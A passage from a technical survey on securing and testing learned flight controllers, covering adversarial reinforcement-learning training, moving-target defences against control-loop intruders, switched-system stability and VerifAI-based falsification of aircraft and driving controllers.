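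These limits allow large, fast changes. The largest change to the rolling-moment coefficient is 0.0204, which equals the effect of about 15 degrees of aileron in the study's aerodynamic model. The rate limit lets the adversary swing from one extreme to the other in four time steps, or 0.16 seconds. This is much harsher than a small model error that stays the same for the whole flight.

For comparison, Marquis and colleagues trained other policies under random changes with the same limits. They trained four policies of each kind and flew each one 1,000 times against an adversary not used in training any of them.

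| Changes during training | Training iterations | Mean path error | Average maximum error | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m | 6.67 |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m | 5.16 |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m | 5.56 |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m | 5.01 |

After 500 iterations, even the worst of the four adversarially trained policies had a lower average maximum error than the best of the eight randomly trained ones. After 100 iterations, however, adversarial training gave the worst results, probably because the policy hadn't yet learned to fly when the adversary began to exploit it. Adversarial training is also slower than random training because each iteration needs separate simulated flights for each player.

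Marquis and colleagues also trained a new policy for 1,000 iterations and compared it with a conventional design, which switches between linear controllers as the aircraft turns and climbs. Under adversarial changes, the learned policy's mean path error was 2.77 metres, against 5.96 metres for the conventional design. This is a good result for learned control, but it provides little evidence about the effect of adversarial training, because the comparison includes no policy trained for 1,000 iterations under random changes. All of these flights were simulated.

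Koopman and Zammit-Mangion's *Enhanced Safety Through AI* describes a policy trained against an adversary, the "Gremlin", which shifts the angle-of-attack reading of a simulated Airbus A320 by up to ten degrees and earns a reward when the aircraft stalls. The researchers tested recovery from a stall at four altitudes, with 100 runs at each. When the offset drifted steadily downwards, the policy trained without the Gremlin took 35 seconds on average to bring the angle of attack below 15 degrees and never regained the target airspeed. The policy trained with the Gremlin took 10 seconds on average and regained the airspeed in 93 per cent of runs.

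The protected policy still took 10 seconds with a healthy sensor, while the unprotected one took half a second. That delay is a serious drawback in a stall, but the protected policy returned to its target altitude in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for the unprotected one. The study trained only one policy of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance. It also moved the aircraft's centre of gravity by 50 inches to test the protected policy on something new, but it reports no such test for the unprotected policy, so it is unclear whether training against the Gremlin helped with this new problem.

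In *REFORMA*, Hsu, Meng and colleagues at Duke University applied the command-mixing formula to a simulated drone. They trained ten adversaries together and let one of the three most damaging ones attack in each round, because a single adversary can get stuck on one extreme tactic. They varied the budget $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 0.012. A separate network estimates the current conditions, including the strength of the attack, from the last 300 steps.

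The table gives hovering scores on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, Hsu and colleagues froze each policy and trained new adversaries to defeat it.

| Training method | No disturbance | α = 0.005 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| One adversary, α = 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Ten adversaries, α = 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
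| REFORMA | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

An adversary that supplies 1% of the command cuts the unprotected drone's score from 0.90 to 0.19. REFORMA recovers much of this loss, but far from all of it. It requires a record of the command the drone actually carried out, because its estimate compares that command with the policy's own. An attacker who altered the commands and hid the change would make this information unavailable.

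*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that trains without an adversary. It keeps a conventional controller and adds a learned policy that only corrects for errors in the aerodynamic model. Training varies the model at random, and the policy receives its last four observations so that it can infer which variation it is flying. A safety filter then changes any command that would take bank or pitch beyond 30 degrees. Because the policy could easily treat the filter's changes as modelling errors and counteract them, the design subtracts them from the error that the policy is trained to reduce.

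In the one simulated scenario that Raguse and colleagues report, the conventional controller exceeded its bank limit but the full design stayed within it. The filter's guarantee assumes known bounds on the modelling error and on how fast that error changes.

### Where the protection can fail

How well adversarial training protects a policy depends on the strength of the adversary. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary policy for a simulated two-legged runner, using the same budget for each attack. The policy scored 7,117 undisturbed, 5,486 under random sensor errors and 489 under the strongest earlier attack. Their learned adversary reduced the score to -660 by making the runner go backwards. Testing with random errors alone would have made the policy look robust. Training against a weak attack can be just as misleading. On a four-legged robot, it raised the worst score only from -872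 to -672, while the strongest version of their method reached 3,765.

The standard way to test a finished policy is to freeze it and train a new adversary against it, as Hsu and colleagues did. Marquis and colleagues instead trained their test adversary against a different controller, which is fair to all the policies but probably not the worst case for any of them. Even training a new adversary against the frozen policy gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and ruling out anything worse requires a proof.

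The alternating loop may also never settle. In the one-state example, suppose each player responds optimally to the other's last move. Against $b = 0.8$, the best gain is 1.875. The adversary then switches to $b = 1.2$, which gives a multiplier of size 0.75. The policy responds with a gain of 1.25, the adversary returns to $b = 0.8$, which gives a multiplier of size 0.5, and the cycle repeats. The gain never reaches 1.5, and wherever training stops, the worst-case multiplier is larger than the 0.48 given by the ordinary average-case gain.

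In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar found a more serious version of this problem, in which greedy alternation can easily destabilise even a linear plant with a quadratic cost. They proposed other update rules, which have stability guarantees in the linear case, according to NeurIPS's 2020 meta-review. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* points out that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy on plants that are hard to stabilise, and it adds a stability constraint to training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) has one player anticipate the other's reply. In the example, a policy that did this would go straight to 1.5.

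Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, observed that a strong adversary keeps a simulated walker on the ground, where it learns little about walking. Their method, RACER, penalises the adversary for attacking when the policy is already in a risky state. Against fresh adversaries, it scored 300 on a running task, compared with 258 for the 2017 method, but the scores varied by almost 50 between training runs. On balancing a cart-pole, the two methods tied at 498, while two others from the intervening years scored only 238 and 301, so the newer methods evidently aren't reliable improvements on every plant.

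Adversarial training can also fail to protect a controller outside the training budget. If $b$ rises to 1.8 in the example, the worst-case gain of 1.5 gives a multiplier of -1.2 and the deviation grows, while the average-case gain gives -0.8 and the deviation still dies out. The worst-case controller fails because it corrects more strongly to prepare for weak controls. Widening the budget helps only until $b$ can lie anywhere between one third and five thirds, at which point no fixed gain guarantees that the deviation shrinks. REFORMA kept its lead slightly beyond its trained range, at α = 0.015, although its score for flying through a gate fell from 0.41 to 0.25.

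### The Georgia Tech learner plays no such game

Seo's learner trains on attacked data but does not solve a minimax problem. It minimises its cost as if the recorded data were clean, and nobody chooses λ to maximise the cost of the resulting policy. In a minimax game, an adversary would examine the learned policy and pick the most harmful λ, and the learner would have to respond.

The off-policy design makes such an exchange awkward. In the 2017 loop, the policy trains against each new disturbance in fresh simulated episodes and receives the resulting reward. The Georgia Tech learner reuses a single recording, so every new move by the adversary would require another data-collection flight. The learner would also have to account for possible errors in the recorded commands, and its equations contain no term for them. Any protection must therefore come from the tolerance that any good feedback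 controller has, or from the random switching that Seo adds during data collection.

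## Moving-target defence in a control loop

An attacker usually has to study a control loop before damaging it precisely. The attacker needs time to record sensor readings, fit a model of the plant and work out which false signals will not trigger the alarm. If the loop never changes, the attacker has as much time as needed. A moving-target defence changes the loop before the attacker can finish. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) describes each change as effectively resetting the attacker's information.

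At best, moving-target defence makes everything an attacker has learned useless each time the system changes. The idea began in computer networks, which can draw new addresses from an enormous supply. A control loop has only a few *modes*, the configurations of actuators, sensors or gains between which it switches, and it eventually returns to each of them. An attacker who has already learned a mode can reuse that knowledge when the mode comes back, provided the attacker notices. The defence therefore depends on how many usable modes the plant has and how hard it is to guess the current one.

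### How random the switching should be

The modes are rarely equally good, so a defender who switches at random sometimes flies with a worse controller than necessary. Kanellopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense Control Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined random switching with a reactive part that responds to attacks. Their method chooses the switching probabilities by weighing expected cost against *entropy*, a standard measure of unpredictability. If mode $i$ costs $c_i$ to run and has probability $p_i$, the problem is

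$$\min_{p}\; \sum_i p_i c_i - \varepsilon H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one mode is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The designer chooses $\varepsilon$, which says how much extra cost a unit of unpredictability is worth. (In the previous section the same letter stood for an adversary's budget.)

The probabilities must add up to one, so the solution uses a multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives $c_i + \varepsilon(\ln p_i + 1) + \mu = 0$, and therefore

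$$p_i = \frac{e^{-c_i/\varepsilon}}{\sum_j e^{-c_j/\varepsilon}}$$

Take three modes with costs of 1, 1.2 and 2.

| ε | Probability of mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | under 0.001 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.36 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the defender's cost is 15 per cent higher than that of the lowest-cost mode. An attacker who always guesses mode 1 is still right 55 per cent of the time.

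Entropy also doesn't measure how much harm a correct guess does. If an attack on mode 2 would crash the aircraft but it could survive attacks on the other modes, the formula still assigns mode 2 a probability of 0.37. Kanellopoulos, Mavridis and colleagues, in *A Moving Target Defense Mechanism based on Spatial Unpredictability for Wireless Communication*, applied the same rule to a receiver that picks one of several transmitters at random to avoid jamming. They chose the probabilities without modelling the attacker, then calculated the most damaging position for a jammer who knows the probabilities but not the next draw. A designer could do the same for an aircraft, but would have to revise the probabilities if the calculated attack did too much damage.

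The expected cost also leaves out the effect of switching, because it adds up the cost of each mode as if that mode ran alone. Switching modes can disturb the plant, and when switching is fast, the disturbance can matter more than all the costs in the sum.

### Catching an attacker with random dynamics

Random switching can also expose an attack. Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from an intruder who can defeat any ordinary alarm. The intruder adds commands $u^a$ to the real ones, uses a model of the plant to calculate their effect, and subtracts that effect from the sensor readings:

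$$x^a_{k+1} = A x^a_k + B u^a_k, \qquad \tilde{y}_k = y_k - C x^a_k$$

Here $x^a$ is the part of the state that the intruder caused, and the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe the plant's motion, its actuators and its sensors. If the intruder's model is right, the readings have exactly the same statistics as in normal operation.

Now suppose the defender changes the matrices at random. In an invented one-state plant, a deviation shrinks at each step to 0.9 or 0.5 of its size, depending on a secret mode. An intruder who has pushed the state by one unit doesn't know whether to subtract 0.9 or 0.5 at the next step. Subtracting the average, 0.7, leaves an error of 0.2 in either mode. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, that error is four standard deviations, which should trigger an alarm.

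The defender needs to know the current mode, and can generate the sequence from a secret seed that works like a cryptographic key. The defence can still work if the intruder knows every mode on the list, as long as the order stays secret. Switching also has to be fast, because the longer the plant stays in one mode, the easier it is to identify.

Changing the plant itself can make it perform worse. To avoid this, another design by Griffioen and colleagues leaves the plant unchanged and attaches an auxiliary system with randomly changing dynamics, such as a circuit with variable resistors and capacitors. The plant drives the auxiliary system but receives nothing back from it, so the original controller works as before. An intruder who disturbs the plant also disturbs the auxiliary system, and to avoid detection would have to fake its readings without knowing its current settings. Another variant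 gives the extra sensors a random nonlinear term that is close to zero in normal operation and grows when the state leaves its usual range.

All these designs require the defender to have an accurate model of every mode, because the alarm compares the readings with the model's prediction. They would be hard to combine with the Georgia Tech learner, whose purpose is to do without such a model.

An intruder without a model might try to fit one, and random switching interferes with that as well. Suppose that the plant follows $x_{t+1} = A_{\theta_t} x_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is noise and the defender draws the mode $\theta_t$ independently at each step. Then

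$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1} \mid x_t] = \Big(\sum_i p_i A_i\Big) x_t$$

An intruder who fits a single linear model by least squares estimates this conditional average of the modes. In the one-state plant with equally likely modes, the fitted factor approaches 0.7, which is not the factor of any mode. More data make the estimate more precise but no more useful for hiding an attack.

This deception only works on an intruder who assumes a single linear model. With little noise, a plot of each state against the previous one would show two straight lines with slopes of 0.9 and 0.5. Anyone who saw the plot would fit two models, and only the secret order would still protect the system.

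### On-off learning and the Georgia Tech version

Sahoo and Vamvoudakis added switching to the learning process in 2020. Their method, as Seo describes it, builds on *Q-learning*, which estimates the future cost of each combination of state and action and picks the action with the lowest estimate. The method applies to linear plants with state feedback $u = Kx$, where each row of the gain matrix $K$ controls one actuator. Setting a row to zero turns that actuator off. The method switches between sets of active actuators, and allows a set only if it keeps the plant *controllable*, meaning that those actuators can still steer every part of the state.

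The number of modes therefore depends on how much redundancy the plant has. Three control surfaces can form seven non-empty sets, but a Cessna could use fewer. In the usual linear model of level flight with fixed throttle, only the elevator controls pitch, so it must stay on. Either the ailerons or the rudder could be off, but not both, which leaves three sets. (With the ailerons off, the rudder would have to roll the aircraft indirectly, by yawing it.) An intruder who guesses at random among three modes is right a third of the time.

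On-off Q-learning also restricts how the gains change during learning, to reduce the cost of using the actuators. Each update applies only the $3s$ steepest changes, where the designer chooses $s$, and leaves the other weights unchanged. *Secure Control for Cyber-Physical Systems under Malicious Attacks* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) also combines moving-target defence with reinforcement learning, in this case against false data sent to the actuators.

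Seo moved the switching from the actuators to the states. The behavioural policy, which flies the aircraft while the computer records data, has one gain for each state. In every block of time, the program picks one state at random and raises its gain from 1 to a larger number $k$:

$$K_i = \begin{cases} k & \text{for the chosen state} \\ 1 & \text{for the others} \end{cases} \qquad u = -\sum_i K_i \tan\!\Big(\frac{h_i(x_i)}{b_i}\Big), \qquad u_b = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{u}{D}\Big)$$

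The function $h_i$ contains the state and the exploration noise, and $b_i$ sets a soft boundary for that state. The tangent rises steeply as its argument approaches $\pi/2$, so the policy pushes back harder as the state nears the boundary. The outer function keeps the command $u_b$ between -1 and 1. For example, with $h_i/b_i = 0.5$, $D = 1$ and no other state contributing, the command has a size of 0.50. Tripling the gain raises it to 0.93. (The thesis's formula would give every control surface the same command, because nothing on its right-hand side depends on the surface. The program presumably uses different functions for each, since otherwise the recording could not separate the effect of the ailerons from that of the rudder.)

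With four states there are four modes, and all the actuators stay on in each. Switching between modes doesn't stop Seo's attacker, who can scale every command by $1+\lambda$ without knowing which gain is high. If $\lambda$ is constant, the strength of the controls inferred from the recording is wrong by the same factor however the gains switch, so unpredictable switching can't correct the bias.

Switching may still help by making the data more varied. Flying the one-state plant with $u = -3x$ throughout gave the learner only one distinct equation. If the plant flies with $u = -3x$ for part of the recording and $u = -2x$ for the rest, the learner gets two different equations and can find both unknowns without any exploration noise. A published timetable of gain changes would do this as well as a secret one. If a controller trained with switching outperforms one trained without it, the improvement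 may therefore come entirely from better exploration. An experimenter could test this by comparing random switching with a fixed timetable that spends the same time on each gain.

Seo also adapted the pruning of updates. From the second iteration onwards, the program calculates how much each actor weight would change, applies the $3s$ largest changes and discards the rest. This step is deterministic, so it adds no unpredictability. It may also invalidate the proof that every policy in the iteration keeps the plant stable, because that proof assumes complete updates.

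This can happen, for example, in an invented plant whose input sets the third derivative of position. The policy is $u = -(k_1 x + k_2 \dot{x} + k_3 \ddot{x})$, and with positive gains the loop is stable exactly when $k_2 k_3 > k_1$. The initial gains are 0.05, 2 and 2, and the running cost is $x^2 + u^2$. One full step of policy iteration gives gains of 10.0, 11.1 and 6.6, which are stable. If the program kept only the largest change, which is in the first gain, the gains would be 10.0, 2 and 2, and the loop would be unstable. Seo's rule keeps at least three changes, so it would discard none in this example, but the Cessna's actor has 48 weights, so the rule could discard some there. If the pruned iteration converges, it ends at a solution of the original equations, since no changes then remain to discard.

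Seo acknowledges that the defence slows convergence and requires more recorded data. A bigger limitation is that the defence operates only during data recording. The program then computes one set of weights and flies the aircraft with them, without any switching, so anyone who attacks the aircraft in service faces a fixed controller and can study it for as long as the aircraft flies.

### Stable modes can make an unstable loop

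A fixed policy does have the advantage that a tester has to examine only one closed loop. If the controller switched in flight, testing each mode separately would not be enough. Consider two modes of a plant with two states:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each mode is stable by itself, because both its eigenvalues are 0.5, but a deviation can grow before it dies out. Under $A_1$, a deviation of one unit in the second state produces two units in the first, which take several steps to disappear. Under $A_2$, a deviation in the first state has the same effect on the second. A switch at the wrong moment therefore passes the enlarged deviation to the mode that enlarges it again. In the long run, switching at every step multiplies the deviation by about 4.5 every two steps.

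If a fair coin flip determines the mode at each step, the average squared deviation, or *second moment*, grows by a factor of about 2.66 per step in the long run. Over ten steps, it grows by a factor of roughly 18,000, and the root-mean-square deviation by a factor of roughly 134. The entropy formula would give these modes finite costs and a finite average, although the switched loop's actual cost is infinite.

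For linear modes there is an exact test. In a *Markov jump system*, the probability of the next mode depends only on the current one. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from mode $i$ to mode $j$, and let $S_j(t)$ be the part of the second-moment matrix that comes from runs in mode $j$ at time $t$. Then

$$S_j(t+1) = \sum_i \pi_{ij}\, A_i\, S_i(t)\, A_i^{\mathsf T}$$

This rule is linear in the entries of the matrices $S_i$, so it can be written as one large matrix. The loop is *mean-square stable* if, without outside noise, the second moment decays to zero from every starting state. This happens exactly when all the eigenvalues of the large matrix have magnitude below one. For four states and four modes the matrix has 64 rows, and a laptop finds its eigenvalues almost instantly. When the draws are independent, it is enough to check the eigenvalues of $\sum_i p_i\, A_i \otimes A_i$,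 where $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. In the coin example the largest eigenvalue is 2.66, so the loop is not mean-square stable.

Slower switching can restore stability. If the loop tosses the coin only every fourth step, the second moment roughly halves from one toss to the next. Alternatively, the loop could keep its current mode with a fixed probability at each step. That probability would have to exceed about 0.91, an average stay of eleven steps or more, because short stays still occur by chance and cause most of the instability. Both remedies help the attacker, since long stays give more time to identify each mode and a fixed four-step schedule makes it easier to predict when the next change can come.

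Mean-square stability describes an average over many runs, so it can make a loop look worse or better than its individual runs. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by either 0.4 or 1.5, with equal probability. The second moment grows by about 20 per cent per step, so the loop fails the test. Yet the deviation dies out in almost every run, because one step of each kind leaves only 0.6 of it. The average grows because of a few rare runs with unusually many 1.5 steps. Conversely, a loop that passes may still exceed a bank limit on some flights before it settles.

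The bigger difficulty is that a learned policy is nonlinear and has no matrices $A_i$. An engineer can approximate the closed loop by a linear one near level flight, but only for small deviations. In the earlier one-state plant with a limited input, a switch that pushed the state beyond $x = 0.6$ would make recovery impossible, even if the linearised modes had passed the test. The test also applies only when the switching probabilities are known and do not depend on the state, so it would not cover an attacker who could influence the choice of mode.

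Simulation can include the nonlinearity and the limits, but switching greatly enlarges the search space. With four modes and 20 blocks of time, each combination of starting state and weather pattern has about 1.1 trillion possible switching sequences. The tester has to sample these sequences too, and record the random seed to be able to repeat a failed flight.

### Attackers who learn the switching

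Seo's attacker ignores the switching, but a more capable one would try to predict it. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an emulated water-treatment plant where the defence changes network addresses, not control laws. Each device moves among 32 virtual addresses, so a blind guess is right 3.1 per cent of the time. An attacker who had learned from earlier assignments predicted the next one in 45.2 per cent of trials. The attacker could exploit regular timing and a type of shuffle that kept each device within its own part of the network. When the defenders varied the interval between changes at random by up to 25 per cent and limited that type of shuffle, the attacker's success rate fell to 8.3 per cent, still more than twice that of blind guessing.

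Changing addresses can also disturb the plant, because a command that arrives late may leave a valve in the wrong position. BALLAST therefore uses a learned model to predict the effect of each change and cancels any that look unsafe. In 50 runs it recorded no safety violations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8 per cent. A comparable learned defence without this check recorded five violations. However, the check could help an attacker who knows that changes stop when a tank is nearly full to predict when the addresses will stay the same.

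In power grids, the defender can alter the electrical properties of transmission lines so that false readings no longer fit the network. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) simulates a grid with 118 connection points and an attacker who trains a neural network on accumulated measurements. The defender detected fewer attacks as the attacker's data grew. Detection fell fastest when the defender always used the plan from a standard optimisation, because similar demand led to similar plans. It fell more slowly when a generative model proposed five plans and the defender took the best, and stayed highest when the defender picked at random among the feasible ones.

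In this case, the generated plans were both more varied and cheaper. Against an attacker who used an outdated grid model, they raised the cost of electricity generation by an average of $1,700 an hour, and the alarm detected 98.5 per cent of attacks. With the optimised plans, the increase was $5,300 and the detection rate was 95.7 per cent. Xiao and Weng attribute the difference partly to the optimiser, which can get stuck on a mediocre plan. The entropy formula's trade-off assumes a fixed list of modes, so a defender who finds better modes can increase variety and reduce cost.

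Xiao and Weng cite an analysis suggesting that hourly changes may be enough for a grid, but an aircraft would need faster ones. Seo's learner derives a controller for the Cessna from 1,200 seconds of recorded flight, so an attacker who could read the same signals would probably need no more than about 20 minutes to learn something useful. The modes would have to change well within that time but slowly enough to keep the aircraft stable, and someone would have to show that such a rate exists.

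### Switching among drone policies

Other controllers switch policies in flight because no single policy is best against every strength of attack. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) gave a simulated drone five policies for avoiding moving obstacles while an attacker tampered with its observations. One was an ordinary policy, and the other four were trained against an adversary that supplied 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of each action. The policy trained at 30 per cent usually held up best, but the 20 per cent policy did better at one intermediate attack strength.

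The drone chooses a policy by *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for finding the best of several options by trial. The program keeps a probability distribution over each policy's success rate, where success means that the attack changes the policy's predicted future reward only a little. It draws one number from each distribution, uses the policy with the highest draw, and updates that policy's distribution with the result. Older results gradually lose weight, so the choice can change when the attack does.

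The draws are random only so that the program keeps trying policies it is unsure about. Panda and Guo prove that if the attack stays the same for long enough, the probability of choosing the best policy approaches one. The entropy of the choice then approaches zero, whereas a moving-target defence deliberately keeps it above zero. An attacker who knew the rule could predict the policy, or could use one kind of attack until the drone settled on a policy and then switch to one that the policy performs badly against.

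Panda and Guo report that, under a strong attack on the observations, the method earned average rewards about 50 per cent higher than those of existing robust methods. The share of flights without a conflict rose by about 5 per cent compared with adversarial training, although the number of conflicts varied less under adversarial training. In a separate test, they falsified the drone's position by a small random amount, and the switching drone again earned higher rewards. Neither test included an attacker who deliberately manipulated the choice of policy. The mathematical guarantees cover rewards, but not whether the drone remains stable while it switches policies.

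## How VerifAI searches for failures

An aircraft's controller can face far more combinations of starting angle, airspeed, wind and turbulence than anyone could simulate, and most of them are harmless. VerifAI looks for the harmful ones by repeatedly picking a set of conditions, simulating it and scoring the result against the specification, often thousands of times. Dreossi and colleagues designed it to work with any controller that the simulator can run, so the tester doesn't need to know the weights of a learned policy.

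### Describing the conditions

The tester first defines the *abstract feature space*, the set of meaningful test parameters that VerifAI searches. For a wings-level controller, these might be starting bank, airspeed and turbulence. One point in the space would be a bank of 12 degrees at 95 knots in light turbulence. VerifAI's *Basic Usage* guide shows how to build a space from continuous ranges and lists of options. Its driving example includes a driver's reaction time of 0.7 to 1 second and the colour of a broken-down car.

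This abstraction matters most for a controller that relies on a camera. A small colour image of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like static. If the search instead varies the time of day and the weather, and the simulator draws the image, every test is a scene that a camera might record. The failures are also easier to understand, because an engineer can learn more from "fails at 8 am under thick cloud" than from a list of altered pixels.

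Ranges alone often allow impossible combinations, such as heavy rain from a clear sky. Testers can avoid these by describing the space in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language whose programs define distributions over scenes. Dreossi and colleagues used Scenic to recreate a real collision between a self-driving car and a car turning left. The program places both cars in their lanes, puts stopped traffic between them to block the view, and randomises the exact positions. Scenic draws a scene and draws again if the scene breaks any of the program's constraints.

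The distribution in a Scenic program was originally fixed, so a search could not concentrate on the conditions that had caused trouble. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) added parameters that an outside search algorithm can set. A tester can now, for example, draw the colours of two cars at random and let the algorithm choose the distance between them.

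### Choosing the next test

VerifAI's *sampler* picks each test. Passive samplers ignore the results of earlier runs. The simplest draws every parameter uniformly at random, which tends to leave gaps. For example, if it draws seven times of day between 6 am and 6 pm, there is a 13 per cent chance that none falls before 9 am.

A *Halton sequence* fills the range more evenly. For one parameter it takes the midpoint, then the quarter points, then the eighths, in a fixed order. The first seven times would be noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7.30 am, 1.30 pm, 10.30 am and 4.30 pm. Other parameters are divided in the same way into thirds, fifths and so on, which stops them all moving together.

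Active samplers use earlier results. *Cross-entropy sampling* divides each range into equal buckets and shifts probability towards those that produced failures. An update might, for example, keep 90 per cent of the old probabilities and give the other 10 per cent to the bucket that has just failed. With four buckets at 0.25 each, three failures in one of them raise its probability to 0.45 and lower the others to 0.18. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the parameters, then tests where the model predicts a bad score or is very uncertain. (Dreossi and colleagues list simulated annealing as passive, but VerifAI's *Search Techniques* page now counts it as active.)

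Active samplers find failures faster, but the failures tend to resemble one another. The *multi-armed bandit sampler* tries to correct this. It takes its name from the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*. For each bucket $j$ it calculates

$$Q_j = \hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}}$$

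and picks the highest. Here $\hat\mu_j$ is the share of tests in the bucket that failed, $T_j$ is the number of tests there and $t$ is the number of tests overall. Suppose that after 100 tests one bucket has 12 failures in 40 and another has 1 in 5. The first scores 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 and the second 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the sampler tries the second, because five tests reveal so little about it.

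In driving tests by Viswanadha and colleagues, the bandit sampler found more failures than Halton sampling. It found slightly fewer than cross-entropy sampling, but they were more widely spread. The bandit sampler keeps a separate tally for each parameter, so it can't directly represent a failure that needs two conditions at once, such as a low sun and a clear sky. Viswanadha and colleagues suggest that future work study how the features vary together.

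The bandit sampler can also search for violations of several requirements with different priorities. The tester arranges the requirements in a *rulebook*, a graph that might place "don't stall" above "hold the heading". In one test, a car had to keep its distance from each of five other vehicles at a crossroads. The sampler used a priority order and ran five simulations at once, and it found runs that violated all five requirements. When Viswanadha and colleagues combined the five into one requirement that was violated only if all five were, cross-entropy sampling found no failures, presumably because it couldn't learn from runs that violated only some of them.

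Chang, Xu and colleagues found in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* that this sampler can get stuck. When it finds a worse failure, it discards what it learned from the lesser ones, including which conditions caused them. Their replacement keeps a running total. Each broken rule adds $2^m$ to a run's *error value*, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it, so a serious failure counts for more without erasing the others. Their rulebooks can also change during a run. For example, staying in lane can rank first on an open road, and avoiding an obstacle can rank first once the car gets close to it.

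### Running and scoring the simulation

VerifAI sends the chosen conditions over a network connection to the simulator, which runs the test and returns a *trajectory*, the record of what happened. Connecting a new simulator mostly means writing a small program that translates conditions into the simulator's settings. Fremont and colleagues connected X-Plane, which Seo also used for the Cessna, through an existing plug-in that exposes aircraft positions and weather as named values.

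The simulation is usually the slowest step. Viswanadha and colleagues report that one run can take a minute or more in a detailed driving simulator. Using five simulators in parallel, they completed 2.7 to 5 times as many runs in the same time. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (Indaheng, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports an average speed-up of 3.1 times, limited partly because VerifAI still chose the tests one after another.

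The *monitor* then scores the trajectory. It can be a Python function or a formula in *metric temporal logic*, which combines operators like "always" and "eventually" with time limits. A run either satisfies the formula or violates it, but VerifAI can also calculate the margin, called the *robustness value*, $\rho$, which is positive for satisfaction and negative for violation. Despite its name, $\rho$ does not measure resistance to attack.

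Take the requirement that an aircraft on the ground always stays within 1.5 metres of the runway's centreline. If $d_t$ is the distance from the line at time $t$, then

$$\rho = \min_t\,(1.5 - |d_t|)$$

"Always" becomes a minimum, so the worst moment decides. Here are two short invented runs with a reading every five seconds.

| | Distances from the centreline (m) | Margins (m) | ρ | Average distance (m) |
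|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1.2, 1.1, 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.12 |
| Run B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.9, 0.6 | 1.4, 1.3, 0.6, -0.4, 0.9 | -0.4 | 0.74 |

Run A passes and run B fails, even though B stays closer to the line on average. A score that adds up distances, as most reinforcement-learning objectives do, would rank B above A.

"Eventually" becomes a maximum. If the aircraft starts well off the line and has ten seconds to reach the permitted strip and stay there, the value is

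$$\rho = \max_{0\le s\le 10}\;\min_{t\ge s}\,(1.5 - |d_t|)$$

For distances of 8, 4, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.0 metres, again five seconds apart, the worst margin is -6.5 counted from the start, -2.5 from five seconds and 0.3 from ten seconds. The largest of these is 0.3, so the run passes.

The robustness value guides the search because it distinguishes between runs that pass. Suppose tests at 11 am, 9 am and 8 am give values of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. A true-or-false monitor would report only three passes, with no indication of which time to test next. The robustness values fall at earlier times, which suggests trying 7 am, when the aircraft may well miss the limit.

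This kind of guidance fails if the score is flat. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *ScenicRules*, a set of driving tests. They first measured how far a car had left the road by the area of the car outside the road. That area stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so a car one metre away scores the same as one fifty metres away. They fixed this by adding a term for distance.

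Mixed units cause another difficulty, because the value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values. Suppose a controller must keep bank within 30 degrees and height within 100 feet of its target. At a bank of 20 degrees and a height error of 85 feet, the margins are 10 degrees and 15 feet. The score is 10, from the bank, even though the height is proportionally much nearer to its limit. A search guided by this score would mostly try to increase the bank. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.33 for the bank and 0.15 for the height, so the score then comes from the height.

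### From failures to causes

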